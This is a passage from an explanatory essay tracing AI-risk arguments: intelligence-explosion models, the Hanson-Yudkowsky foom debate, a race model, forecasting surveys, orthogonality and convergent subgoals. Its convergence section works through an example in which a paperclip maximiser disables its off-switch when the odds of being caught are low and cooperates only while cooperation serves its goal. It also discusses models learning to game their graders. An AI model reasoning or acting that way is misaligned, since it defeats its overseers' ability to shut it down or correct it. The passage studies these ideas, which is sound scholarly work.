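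Academics mostly ignored the argument for the next four decades, while people on internet forums and at the Singularity Institute's workshops discussed it at length. David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2009 and then tried to put the argument in a form that other philosophers could criticise. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" was a system as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument was:

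1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

By "before long" Chalmers meant within centuries, and by "soon after" he meant within decades. He kept these limits loose so that sceptics could not dismiss the argument by pointing out how far off AI seemed. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Each step of the argument also assumes that nothing, such as a nuclear war or a decision to halt the research, stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others.

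The third premise is the hardest to support. Engineers can usually improve a working method slightly, which may be enough to get from AI to AI+, but a slight improvement would not produce a system as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice. Chalmers needed what he called the proportionality thesis: within some class of systems, any increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

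Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that the gains might shrink. If the first generation improves on its designer by 10 points, the next by 5 and the next by 2.5, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. Chalmers answered in a second article, *The Singularity*, which replied to 26 commentaries. He said his argument required every step to be at least some fixed size, so a shrinking series was not a counterexample. This is correct, but it leaves open whether each generation can design one that is better by that amount. Chalmers admitted that he had no knockdown argument that AI++ was possible, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis.

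He also relayed a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. A "superteacher", better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching, could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one, presumably because pupils' brains limit what any teacher can achieve. That limit may not apply to a machine with replaceable hardware. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone cannot establish that an explosion will happen. Whether one happens depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

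### The return on reinvested thinking

A simple growth equation illustrates the possibilities. Let *I* be the intelligence of a system that works on improving itself, and suppose that it grows at the rate

d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *I*^*k*,

where *c* sets the initial pace. If *k* is 1, a system that is twice as capable makes improvements that are twice as large in the same time, which produces steady exponential growth, as with compound interest. If *k* is below 1, improvements get harder to find faster than the system gets better at finding them, and each doubling takes longer than the last. If *k* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the equation reaches infinity at a definite date. The table starts all three cases at *I* = 1, growing at 10% a year.

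| Years from start | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 7.4 | infinite at year 10 |

An observer could hardly tell the cases apart for the first five years. With *k* = 2, the doublings take 5 years, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on, so infinitely many fit into ten years. No physical system can grow without limit, so the equation must eventually fail, but that could happen long after the system has surpassed human ability.

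An old argument supposes that human researchers double the speed of computer chips every 18 months, and then become programs running on those chips. Chip speed *y* grows in proportion to itself in the researchers' own time, which passes *y* times as fast as calendar time, so d*y*/d*t* is proportional to *y*². Yudkowsky (2013) gave a rough version in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, in which the doublings take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He did not believe the numbers, and he expected better algorithms to matter more than faster chips. But he thought the argument contained an important hint, because people had kept improving chips without being able to speed up their own brains.

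The paper's central quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much extra thinking ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve its hardware or algorithms. Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear reactor's multiplication factor, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. The reaction grows if this factor is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Enrico Fermi's first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, had a factor of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a factor of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

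In AI, a factor below 1 gives what Yudkowsky called an intelligence fizzle. On many computing problems, each step of progress takes several times as much work as the last, so the return on work *w* might be only log(*w*). In base 10, an AI that does 1,000 units of work gains 3. If it adds those 3 units to its effort, its gain rises only to log(1,003), or about 3.001, so the process has effectively stopped.

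A factor slightly above 1 gives an intelligence combustion, in which AI systems take over a growing share of the world's research. Economic growth speeds up gradually, as it would if the supply of skilled workers kept increasing.

If the factor is well above 1 and the gains arrive quickly, there is an explosion. An AI improves its own code and rents or steals more computers, so it does not have to wait for anyone to build a chip factory. In Yudkowsky's example, it then works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the proteins to build molecular machines.

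Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion, mainly on the evidence of human evolution. Natural selection cannot plan ahead, yet it did not need ten times as long for each successive improvement in the brains of human ancestors. He argued that a mind making similar improvements should accelerate if it also became better at improving itself. He therefore expected a self-improving system either to stall without outside help or to improve explosively, with only a narrow range in between.

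He also listed evidence that fits this view less well. Chess programs need exponentially more computing power for steady gains in playing strength. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, but he doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. Other evidence from chess supports his view. The program Deep Rybka 3 used roughly a fifth of the computing power of Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov, but was rated 3,202, about 500 points higher. He concluded that no single curve described all these cases and that researchers should model the causes behind each one.

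The evolutionary evidence is thin. It comes from one lineage, and Yudkowsky conceded that selection for intelligence had almost certainly intensified over time, which could hide diminishing returns. He also acknowledged that he had posed a problem without solving it. The paper does not estimate the return on reinvestment, so his confidence in an explosion came from informal argument.

### Hanson's case for gradual, shared growth

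Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias in late 2008 about "foom", their word for the sudden rise of one AI. MIRI later collected the posts in a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson agreed that machine intelligence could make the world economy grow far faster, but he doubted that a single project with a tiny part of the world's resources could overtake everyone else.

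Hanson asked readers to imagine an investor considering UberTool, a company that plans to improve a set of tools, use them to make better tools, and keep the results secret until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Although the team had a long lead on the most powerful invention of the century, it did not come to dominate any industry, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

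Yudkowsky found the comparison baffling, because Engelbart's tools had not changed his team's brains. He described the history of life as a series of "optimisers", processes that find rare good designs among many bad ones. Natural selection produced cats, which did not change how natural selection works, and people developed science without redesigning their brains. He argued that an AI that could rewrite its own code would be the first optimiser able to change every part of itself.

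Hanson tested this idea against history. If changes to the optimiser matter most, the invention of writing and of scientific method should have caused the great accelerations in human growth. But few early farmers could write, and what people wrote did little for farming. For industry, Hanson thought the key was networks of specialists, which became possible only once the economy was large and dense enough. Yudkowsky replied that he had never claimed every large change worked through the optimiser. He argued that people had achieved this much without self-improvement, and that progress would be much faster with it. If so, Hanson's examples don't count against his theory, but history also offers little support for it. Hanson asked why anyone should expect such a change to cause the next acceleration if none had caused the earlier ones.

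They also disagreed about how far ahead the leader would be. Hanson argued that humans left chimpanzees behind because chimpanzees could not copy human innovations, whereas farmers and factory owners gained much smaller leads because their knowledge leaked to competitors. He expected knowledge to leak from AI projects too. In a later book, which Muehlhauser quotes, he added that over 60 years of research, the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference to their performance. He compared the idea of a lone AI taking over to a "super-villain comic book plot".

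A dispute about method lay behind this. Hanson argued in *Foom Debate, Again* that the economics of growth was the best available guide, because other studies of growth mostly deal with much more limited systems. Yudkowsky answered that people pick whichever comparison they like. Hanson compared AI with farming and industry, Kurzweil compared it with the steady improvement of chips, and others compared it with failed prophecies of a new world. Still, by 2013 Yudkowsky had moved some way towards Hanson's view. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared ideas, and he now called an outcome with many AIs at similar levels "not completely unthinkable".

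Events up to 2026 have favoured Hanson on the narrow question of who would be ahead. Several companies have built comparable systems with methods that draw on the same published research. In Yudkowsky's example, a rising superintelligence solved the prediction of protein structures, but DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program that could not improve itself, largely did so in 2020. None of this shows what will happen once AI does most AI research, which was the situation Yudkowsky was talking about.

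### Whole brain emulation

Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be copies of people, made by whole brain emulation. Researchers would scan a brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a model of its cells and connections, and run the model on a computer. If the model were accurate enough, it would behave like the person scanned. FHI's Sandberg and Bostrom wrote a technical study of emulation in 2008. Chalmers used emulation to support his first premise because it requires no theory of intelligence. If the brain is a machine, and people can eventually emulate that machine, there will be AI. A critic could deny that the brain is a machine, that anyone will ever be able to copy it, or that the copy would be intelligent. Chalmers avoided the last objection by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour.

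In the scenario Hanson set out in the debate, few investors back a brain emulation project with a 1% chance of success while it costs a trillion dollars, but dozens of groups try once the cost falls below a billion. The winner is probably no more than a year ahead, because there are few ways to emulate a brain. It finds some easy ways to make its emulation cheaper, then harder ones, and starts selling copies when they cost less than the wages of the workers they replace. Nobody takes over the world, but the owners become enormously rich and the economy settles into a faster rate of growth.

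Carl Shulman, who later worked at MIRI, replied that copying would give the leader a decisive advantage. He argued that a government could scan a few loyal experts, turn thousands of specialists into millions, run them at high speed, and restore them from saved versions whenever their loyalty drifted. Such a workforce could keep secrets and stick together better than any company or army in history. Hanson thought copies would quarrel, as twins do, and that profit-seeking projects would choose people for their skills rather than fanatical loyalty. He said Shulman's comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants", and that people who expect total war help to bring it about. Shulman answered that he did not think peace was impossible, but that a race for a prize only one side could win would be unstable without treaties or something similar.

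Hanson had assumed that engineers could make emulations many times more efficient by cutting corners. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who understood the brain well enough to do this without driving the emulation mad could also make it smarter, and would then be close to building a self-improving AI. So far machine learning has advanced much faster than emulation, which counts against Hanson's expectation that emulations would come first but does not settle how they would have affected the economy.

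### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) later turned Shulman's worry about an unstable race into a mathematical model. It assumes that several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and that each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

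A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, but thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The larger *µ* is, the more the race depends on ability rather than on cutting corners. Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

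Suppose two teams, with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If both choose full safety, each wins half the time and has an expected value of 0.5. A team that cuts its safety to 0.9 wins about 55% of the time, but its AI works in only 90% of those cases, so its expected value falls to about 0.494. So neither team reduces its safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

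If each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rival's, each chooses *s* = *x*/2 in equilibrium. If the rival does this, its score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so a team that picks safety *s* wins with probability *x* − *s*. Its expected value is (*x* − *s*) × *s*, which is highest at *s* = *x*/2. Weak teams choose low safety because they would otherwise lose. The average risk of disaster is one third.

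If both teams' capabilities are public, only the gap between them matters. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3. Its rival can overtake only by choosing a safety level at least 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader picks 0.3, the rival would have to drop to zero, which guarantees a disaster and gains it nothing. If the leader picks anything higher, the rival has a reason to overtake. So the leader chooses 0.3, which carries a 70% risk of disaster. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is 5/12, or about 42%.

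| What teams know (*e* = 1, *µ* = 2) | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, more knowledge makes the race more dangerous because teams can see when a gamble is worthwhile. Armstrong and colleagues found that complete ignorance is always safest, but that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when both enmity and *µ* are low. Adding teams usually raises the risk. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and *µ* is high, because then only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At *µ* = 10 and *e* = 1, the risk is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

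In the two-team example, halving enmity cuts the risk from 33% to 19% with private information and from 42% to 23% with public information. The paper's advice was therefore to build trust, share discoveries and merge projects. Its advice on secrecy was more cautious, because secrecy can reduce risk in the model but makes it harder for real teams to trust each other.

The numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. The model has no government that can punish a reckless team, and it assumes that safety only slows a team down, although a company may need a reliable system to sell anything. With *e* = 1, it also assumes that a team considers losing as bad as a catastrophe, which is extreme if the catastrophe would kill the team as well. The model does show that a race can produce a high risk even when every team would rather have a safe AI than a dangerous one.

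### Forecasts then and now

Early forecasts of human-level AI were mostly individual guesses. Chalmers listed Good's prediction of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030, Yudkowsky's 1996 prediction of 2021 (which he later withdrew), and Kurzweil's prediction of 2030. FHI and the Singularity Institute tried to improve on these guesses by surveying groups of people and studying past predictions.

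At FHI's January 2011 conference on machine intelligence, Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants when they expected human-level machine intelligence, assuming no global catastrophe intervened. The median answers from the 35 people who replied were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance. People who attend a conference on machine intelligence are likely to take it more seriously than their colleagues, so the survey doesn't measure what AI researchers in general thought.

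In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, collected by the Singularity Institute and dating back to 1950. Over a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala found no evidence for the popular theory that people tend to predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lifetimes. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, which suggested that expertise did not help in predicting AI.

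That last finding was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and they acknowledged the error. When AI Impacts sorted the predictors by occupation, it found that people working specifically on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. This could be because they knew more or because optimists choose to work on AGI, and the data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

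Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey of four groups in 2012 and 2013 and published it as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They defined high-level machine intelligence as one that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

| Group | Asked | Replied | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
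| AGI conferences in Oxford | 111 | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The overall response rate was 31%, and 72 of the 170 replies came from the AGI conferences, which helped to pull the overall 50% date forward to 2040. The respondents gave a median 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence, but only 10% within two years, so few of them expected the explosion to be as sudden as Yudkowsky did. On average they gave a 31% probability that the long-run effect on humanity would be bad, including 18% for "extremely bad", meaning an existential catastrophe. The most cited authors gave 21% and 8%, which is still high for people with no connection to the groups raising the alarm, although the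 71 who did not reply may have been less worried.

Some later forecasters expected events to move much faster. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and reach superintelligence around the end of that year. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had thought such a fast transition unlikely. The scenario depends on the feedback that Good and Yudkowsky described, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. It describes how an intelligence explosion could unfold, but it is not evidence that the return on reinvested work is high enough to cause one.

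## Why a superintelligence's goals might be dangerous

However suddenly superintelligence arrives, its effects will depend on what it is trying to achieve. The Singularity Institute and FHI both feared that it might pursue goals that leave no room for people. They shared an argument with four premises:

1. Capability: AI may become so much better than people at achieving goals that they can no longer stop it.
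2. Orthogonality: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake.
3. Convergence: agents with very different final goals would share subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources.
4. Default failure: unless developers solve a hard problem first, the goals that their AI ends up with will miss most of what people value.

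Yudkowsky based default failure mainly on the complexity of human values, which he thought nobody could capture in a short list of instructions.

The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, which Bostrom (2003) used in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to show how a well-meaning team might cause a catastrophe. The programmers make a mistake in designing the goal system and create a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It harms people because they are in the way of its goal, not because it hates them or makes an error in its reasoning.

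The premises support different conclusions depending on how many of them a person accepts.

| Premises accepted | Conclusion | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality | High intelligence does not guarantee good goals | A brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist |
| Orthogonality and convergence | An agent with a harmless-sounding goal may have reason to compete with people | It would have a use for all the metal and energy it could get |
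| Orthogonality, convergence and capability | If anyone builds such an agent, people may lose the competition | Nobody could switch it off |
| All four | Disaster is likely unless someone solves the problem of goals in time | Developers will probably build something with the same fault |

Only default failure concerns the goals that real AIs will probably have. Without it, the argument shows how a disaster could happen, but not that one is likely. Suppose that capability has a probability of 80%, default failure 70% if capability holds, and convergence 80% if both hold. The chance of disaster by this route is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 45%. For that chance to reach 95%, each of the three would need a probability of about 98%. The calculation leaves out orthogonality because if dangerous goals are likely, they are also possible. Orthogonality still matters as an answer to people who expect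 a sufficiently intelligent machine to see that its goals are bad and correct them.

### Orthogonality

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the orthogonality thesis its usual form, which treats intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes" that can vary independently. In principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. He allowed for a few exceptions, such as a very simple system that might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, or a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long.

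Bostrom added in a note that the thesis is about what is logically possible. It does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they chose. It also does not imply that an AI's goals will be random, although readers have often taken it that way. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a later critique, attributes this misreading to the name. In two discussions on a statistics forum, the most popular answers took "orthogonal" to mean "not correlated", which would make the thesis a claim about the AIs that people are likely to build. Bostrom did make one claim of that kind, with little argument, when he wrote that it was "probably technically easier" to build a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi than one that values human welfare.

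Stuart Armstrong (2013) defended a narrower thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He conceded that orthogonality is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence and others would take five planets' worth of material to write down. Leaving those aside, he argued that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He began with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, which maximises whatever reward signal it is given. He then imagined asking such an agent to design a smaller AI that could exist in the real world and serve the same goal. Anyone who denies orthogonality has to claim that even this agent would fail for some goals.

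Armstrong made a weaker claim about AIs that people could actually build. He pointed out that human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and argued that if engineers can build a human-level AI, they can build one with any goal that some person has had. A superintelligence might be different, because people would have to create it through a long process that could push its goals in one direction. Armstrong replied that a system able to answer questions accurately could advise a simpler AI with any goal, and the pair would act as a superintelligence with that goal. He did not regard this as a proof, but he concluded that high intelligence places "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals. He thought this conclusion was useful to designers mainly as a warning.

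### Convergent subgoals

Some of an agent's behaviour may be predictable even if its final goal is unknown. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, explored this idea at the first AGI conference in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would have certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". They would try to improve themselves, make their goals precise, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

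Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People have no urge to fill in tax returns, but most do it because not doing it would interfere with nearly everything else they want. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some subgoals would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The five he discussed were preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology, and acquiring more resources.

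An AI can have a reason to preserve itself even if self-preservation is not part of its goal. Suppose that a paperclip maximiser will make 10 million paperclips if it keeps running and none if its operators switch it off, and that there is a 20% chance they will do so tomorrow. If it does nothing, it can expect to make 0.8 × 10 million = 8 million paperclips. If it can disable the switch but would make 1,000 fewer paperclips as a result, it can expect to make 9,999,000, so it disables the switch. The same reasoning applies to an AI whose goal is to cure patients.

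Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the operators notice the attempt and shut the AI down immediately. Its expected output if it tries falls to about 7 million, so it leaves the switch alone. Its goal has not changed, and it would make the attempt if the chance of being caught fell far enough. Bostrom similarly warned that an AI that makes paperclips or calculates pi might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation served its goal, so good behaviour during that time would be weak evidence about what it would do later.

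Even an AI with a modest goal can use a lot of resources. Bostrom considered an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, there is still a tiny chance it has miscounted, so it can always increase the probability of success a little by checking again with better instruments. It will keep using resources to check unless something else would serve its goal better.

Bostrom set out many of the thesis's limits. An agent might change its final goals to win the trust of trading partners, or drop part of a goal that takes too many resources to store. Greater intelligence is not always worth the resources it requires. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, digests part of its own brain once it has attached itself to a rock. Acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that can't use them efficiently or has equally powerful rivals. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic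 AI drives* adds the case of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Designers could therefore in principle build an AI without the dangerous subgoals, but most of these exceptions require an unusual goal or situation.

### How certain was the danger?

Yudkowsky and Bostrom used similar premises but wrote about them very differently. In MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), Yudkowsky wrote that programming a self-improving AI with a collection of good-sounding ideas "will lead to a bad outcome". He summed up the convergence premise by saying that the AI neither loves nor hates you, but "you are made of atoms it can use for something else". He concluded that the world needed a Friendly AI project with a decisive advantage over less careful ones. Bostrom, writing for an academic journal, concluded that "we cannot blithely assume" that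 a superintelligence would share human values or leave people alone.

Ben Goertzel, an AGI developer and former director of research at the Singularity Institute, objected to the stronger version. When he described his own AGI project on his blog, supporters of the institute replied that it would kill everyone if it succeeded. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) defined the Scary Idea as the claim that progress towards advanced AGI without a "provably non-dangerous" design is highly likely to end the human race. He accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity, but argued that showing this is possible is very different from showing that it is likely.

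Goertzel said he had never found a clear argument for the Scary Idea, so he put one together from conversations and online posts. In his version, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift away from them. An AGI is fairly likely to improve itself too quickly for anyone to intervene, and unless it started from a provably friendly design, it would probably end up with no respect for people's right to exist. Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. He also doubted that anyone could prove a real AGI safe, partly because nobody knows how to turn an everyday idea such as "safety" into a mathematically precise goal.

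Goertzel pressed the point about random minds in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), a written debate with Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's director. He recalled that Anna Salamon of the institute had told a university class in 2010 that a superhuman AGI without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that a mind chosen at random had effectively no chance of being friendly. Goertzel answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He said developers would choose goals that looked friendly and a roughly human-like design, then raise the AI with care and make it part of society. By his account, Salamon then claimed only that the risk was not zero.

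Goertzel was right that the danger of random minds is weak evidence about the minds engineers would build. Most ways of arranging a tonne of metal will not fly, but aeroplanes can still be safe because engineers do not arrange metal at random. The institute's better reply was that aiming at a good goal and narrowly missing could be almost as bad as not aiming at all. In 2013 Yudkowsky compared this to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which does not reach someone who is 90% similar to the person you wanted. Goertzel thought human values were more robust, since they have changed throughout history and take many forms today. The two sides therefore disagreed about how far an AI's goals could miss and still lead to a good future, and neither had a way to measure this.

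Goertzel also rejected orthogonality as a guide to real systems. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, he proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", that intelligence and final goals are closely linked in practice. He doubted that a real superintelligence would keep a goal as stupid as turning every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse. He thought that real minds are only partly driven by explicit goals, and that a mind that interacted freely with the world would drift away from that goal. Muehlhauser replied that the goal would not be stupid by the AI's own standards, and that the AI would have reason to protect it. A reader added that plenty of intelligent people are fascinated by the digits of pi.

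Goertzel's objection to convergence was more precise. He accepted that some subgoals are useful for a wide range of final goals, but denied that AIs would therefore pursue them. He thought this inference assumed a process like natural selection, in which AIs compete for resources and the ones that grab the most survive. The paperclip calculation involves no competitors, so the inference does not depend on competition. But the calculation does assume an AI that plans far ahead to achieve a fixed goal, and Goertzel doubted that this would describe a real superintelligence well.

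In March 2012 Muehlhauser conceded that although the Scary Idea was a common view at the Singularity Institute, "a clear, formal argument for it has never been published", at least to his satisfaction. Bostrom argued for much less than the Scary Idea in his paper, which appeared two months later. By July 2015, MIRI had restated the case in more measured terms in *Four Background Claims*, saying that highly intelligent AI would not be beneficial "by default".

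The disagreement affected what people thought AI researchers should do. Someone who fully accepted the Scary Idea would not build AGI, or even publish theories about how to build it. Goertzel wanted to make early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot helpers, study how they behaved, and then decide whether to continue or pause. He argued that delay would also harm people, because AGI could help cure diseases that kill people every day. His plan depended on early systems being too weak to escape control while researchers learned from them. He expected them to be, because he thought a sudden takeoff was very unlikely before an AI had clearly reached the level of a highly intelligent person.

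### Whether intelligence leads to morality

Some philosophers and AI researchers were more optimistic because they expected any sufficiently intelligent being to discover how it ought to behave. András Kornai, a computational linguist, drew on the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of other agents or contradict itself. Mark Waser, an AI researcher, described ethics as an "attractor" towards which intelligent systems would move. Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, makes this more plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

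Bostrom accepted in 2003 that a superintelligence could be better than people at moral reasoning, but he thought its designers would still have to decide what it initially cared about. In 2012 he argued that orthogonality could hold even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them. An agent might be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty full understanding requires. He used Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at getting what he wants.

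Armstrong gave another argument against the idea that superintelligences would converge on morality. If they all ended up with the same values, a team trying to build an immoral AI would fail even if it knew about this tendency and did everything it could to prevent it. An AI that tried to keep its own goals while improving itself would also fail. He repeated an online commentator's question about how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. In an online draft of *General purpose intelligence*, he said he aimed to make people justify their expectation that AI would automatically become moral.

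Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon later raised a more difficult objection, arguing that the case for AI risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI will surpass people is about general intelligence, while orthogonality is about the narrower skill of achieving given goals. A person with general intelligence can ask whether a goal is worth having. If a superintelligence can do this too, orthogonality might not apply to it, and if it can't, it might lack an ability it would need to defeat humanity.

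Bostrom's point about keeping final goals unchanged is a partial answer. A paperclip maximiser could examine its goal and understand every argument against it, but it would judge a proposed change by its effect on the number of paperclips, and giving up the goal would usually mean fewer of them. This argument is persuasive for an agent with one clear, fixed goal, but weaker for a mind more like a person's, with conflicting aims and some uncertainty about what it wants, since such a mind might change after thinking about its goals. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects what he calls the practical version of orthogonality because it would mean giving up on education and knowledge as ways to make people morally better. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* quotes him in support of a wider challenge to the thesis. But the evidence that education improves people comes entirely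 from humans, who already have some concern for others.

### Goals that change with experience

Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, thought the argument described a kind of machine that nobody would build. He defined intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge and computing resources are insufficient, as he thought they always are outside mathematics. In Muehlhauser and Wang (2012), *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, he argued that a system that adapts in this way constantly derives new goals from its experience, and that these can conflict with the goals its designers gave it. He concluded that an AI's safety would depend more on how well it was educated than on how well it was designed, and that researchers would have to learn how to educate AIs by working with early ones.

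Wang did not reject orthogonality. He called intelligence "morally neutral" and said that designers could start a system with any goals, but he denied that those goals would stay in control. Muehlhauser answered that an advanced AI would change its subgoals as it learned but would have reason to preserve its final goals. Wang did not answer this point, and replied that both of them had made their beliefs clear and that readers could judge.

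If Wang was right, a single-minded paperclip maximiser and a guarantee of safety are both unlikely. He accepted this, and compared the demand for a safe design to requiring parents to have only babies who will never become criminals. A reader of the dialogue found the comparison alarming. Parents often fail, even though they start with a child whose drives and physical limits are familiar. Wang also thought it wrong to ask others to slow their research when nobody knew enough about AGI to show that it was dangerous. His account explains why a proof of safety might be unattainable, but gives no reason to expect an AI's goals to become more like human ones.

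### Goals that models acquire in training

Researchers can now test parts of this debate on today's AI systems. Developers train a language model to predict text, most of which people wrote, rather than writing a utility function into it. They then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour a grader scores highly. The result is much closer to the human-influenced, educated systems that Goertzel and Wang imagined than to a mind picked at random. But the grader can only score what it can check, so a model could learn to aim for a high score instead of what its developers wanted the score to measure.

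Researchers could test for this effect by putting a model in a situation where its grader rewards one behaviour and its users want another, and seeing which it produces. If training made the model more likely to produce the rewarded behaviour, that would be evidence for a modest form of default failure, because the model would have picked up a tendency nobody asked for.

Such a result would not show that the model had a fixed final goal or that it would resist losing the tendency. The unwanted aim might also be close to the intended one, which would fit Goertzel's point that developers do not build minds at random. He and Yudkowsky could not settle whether such a small difference would be harmless or disastrous in a much more capable system.

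Goertzel objected that useful subgoals would become common only if something like natural selection chose between AIs. Reinforcement learning is roughly such a process, although it selects between behaviours within one model rather than between competing machines. If training on many different tasks favours strategies that work in all of them, an AI could acquire a generally useful aim without first working out, as Bostrom's agents do, that the aim would serve some other goal.

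## Friendly AI and the problem of specifying human values

If developers are likely to give a superintelligence the wrong goals by default, someone has to work out what the right goals would be. The Singularity Institute used the term "Friendly AI" for an AI that had the right goals and kept them as it improved itself. Between 2001 and 2011, Yudkowsky developed the idea in three main texts and dropped parts of it.

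### From friendly behaviour to complex values

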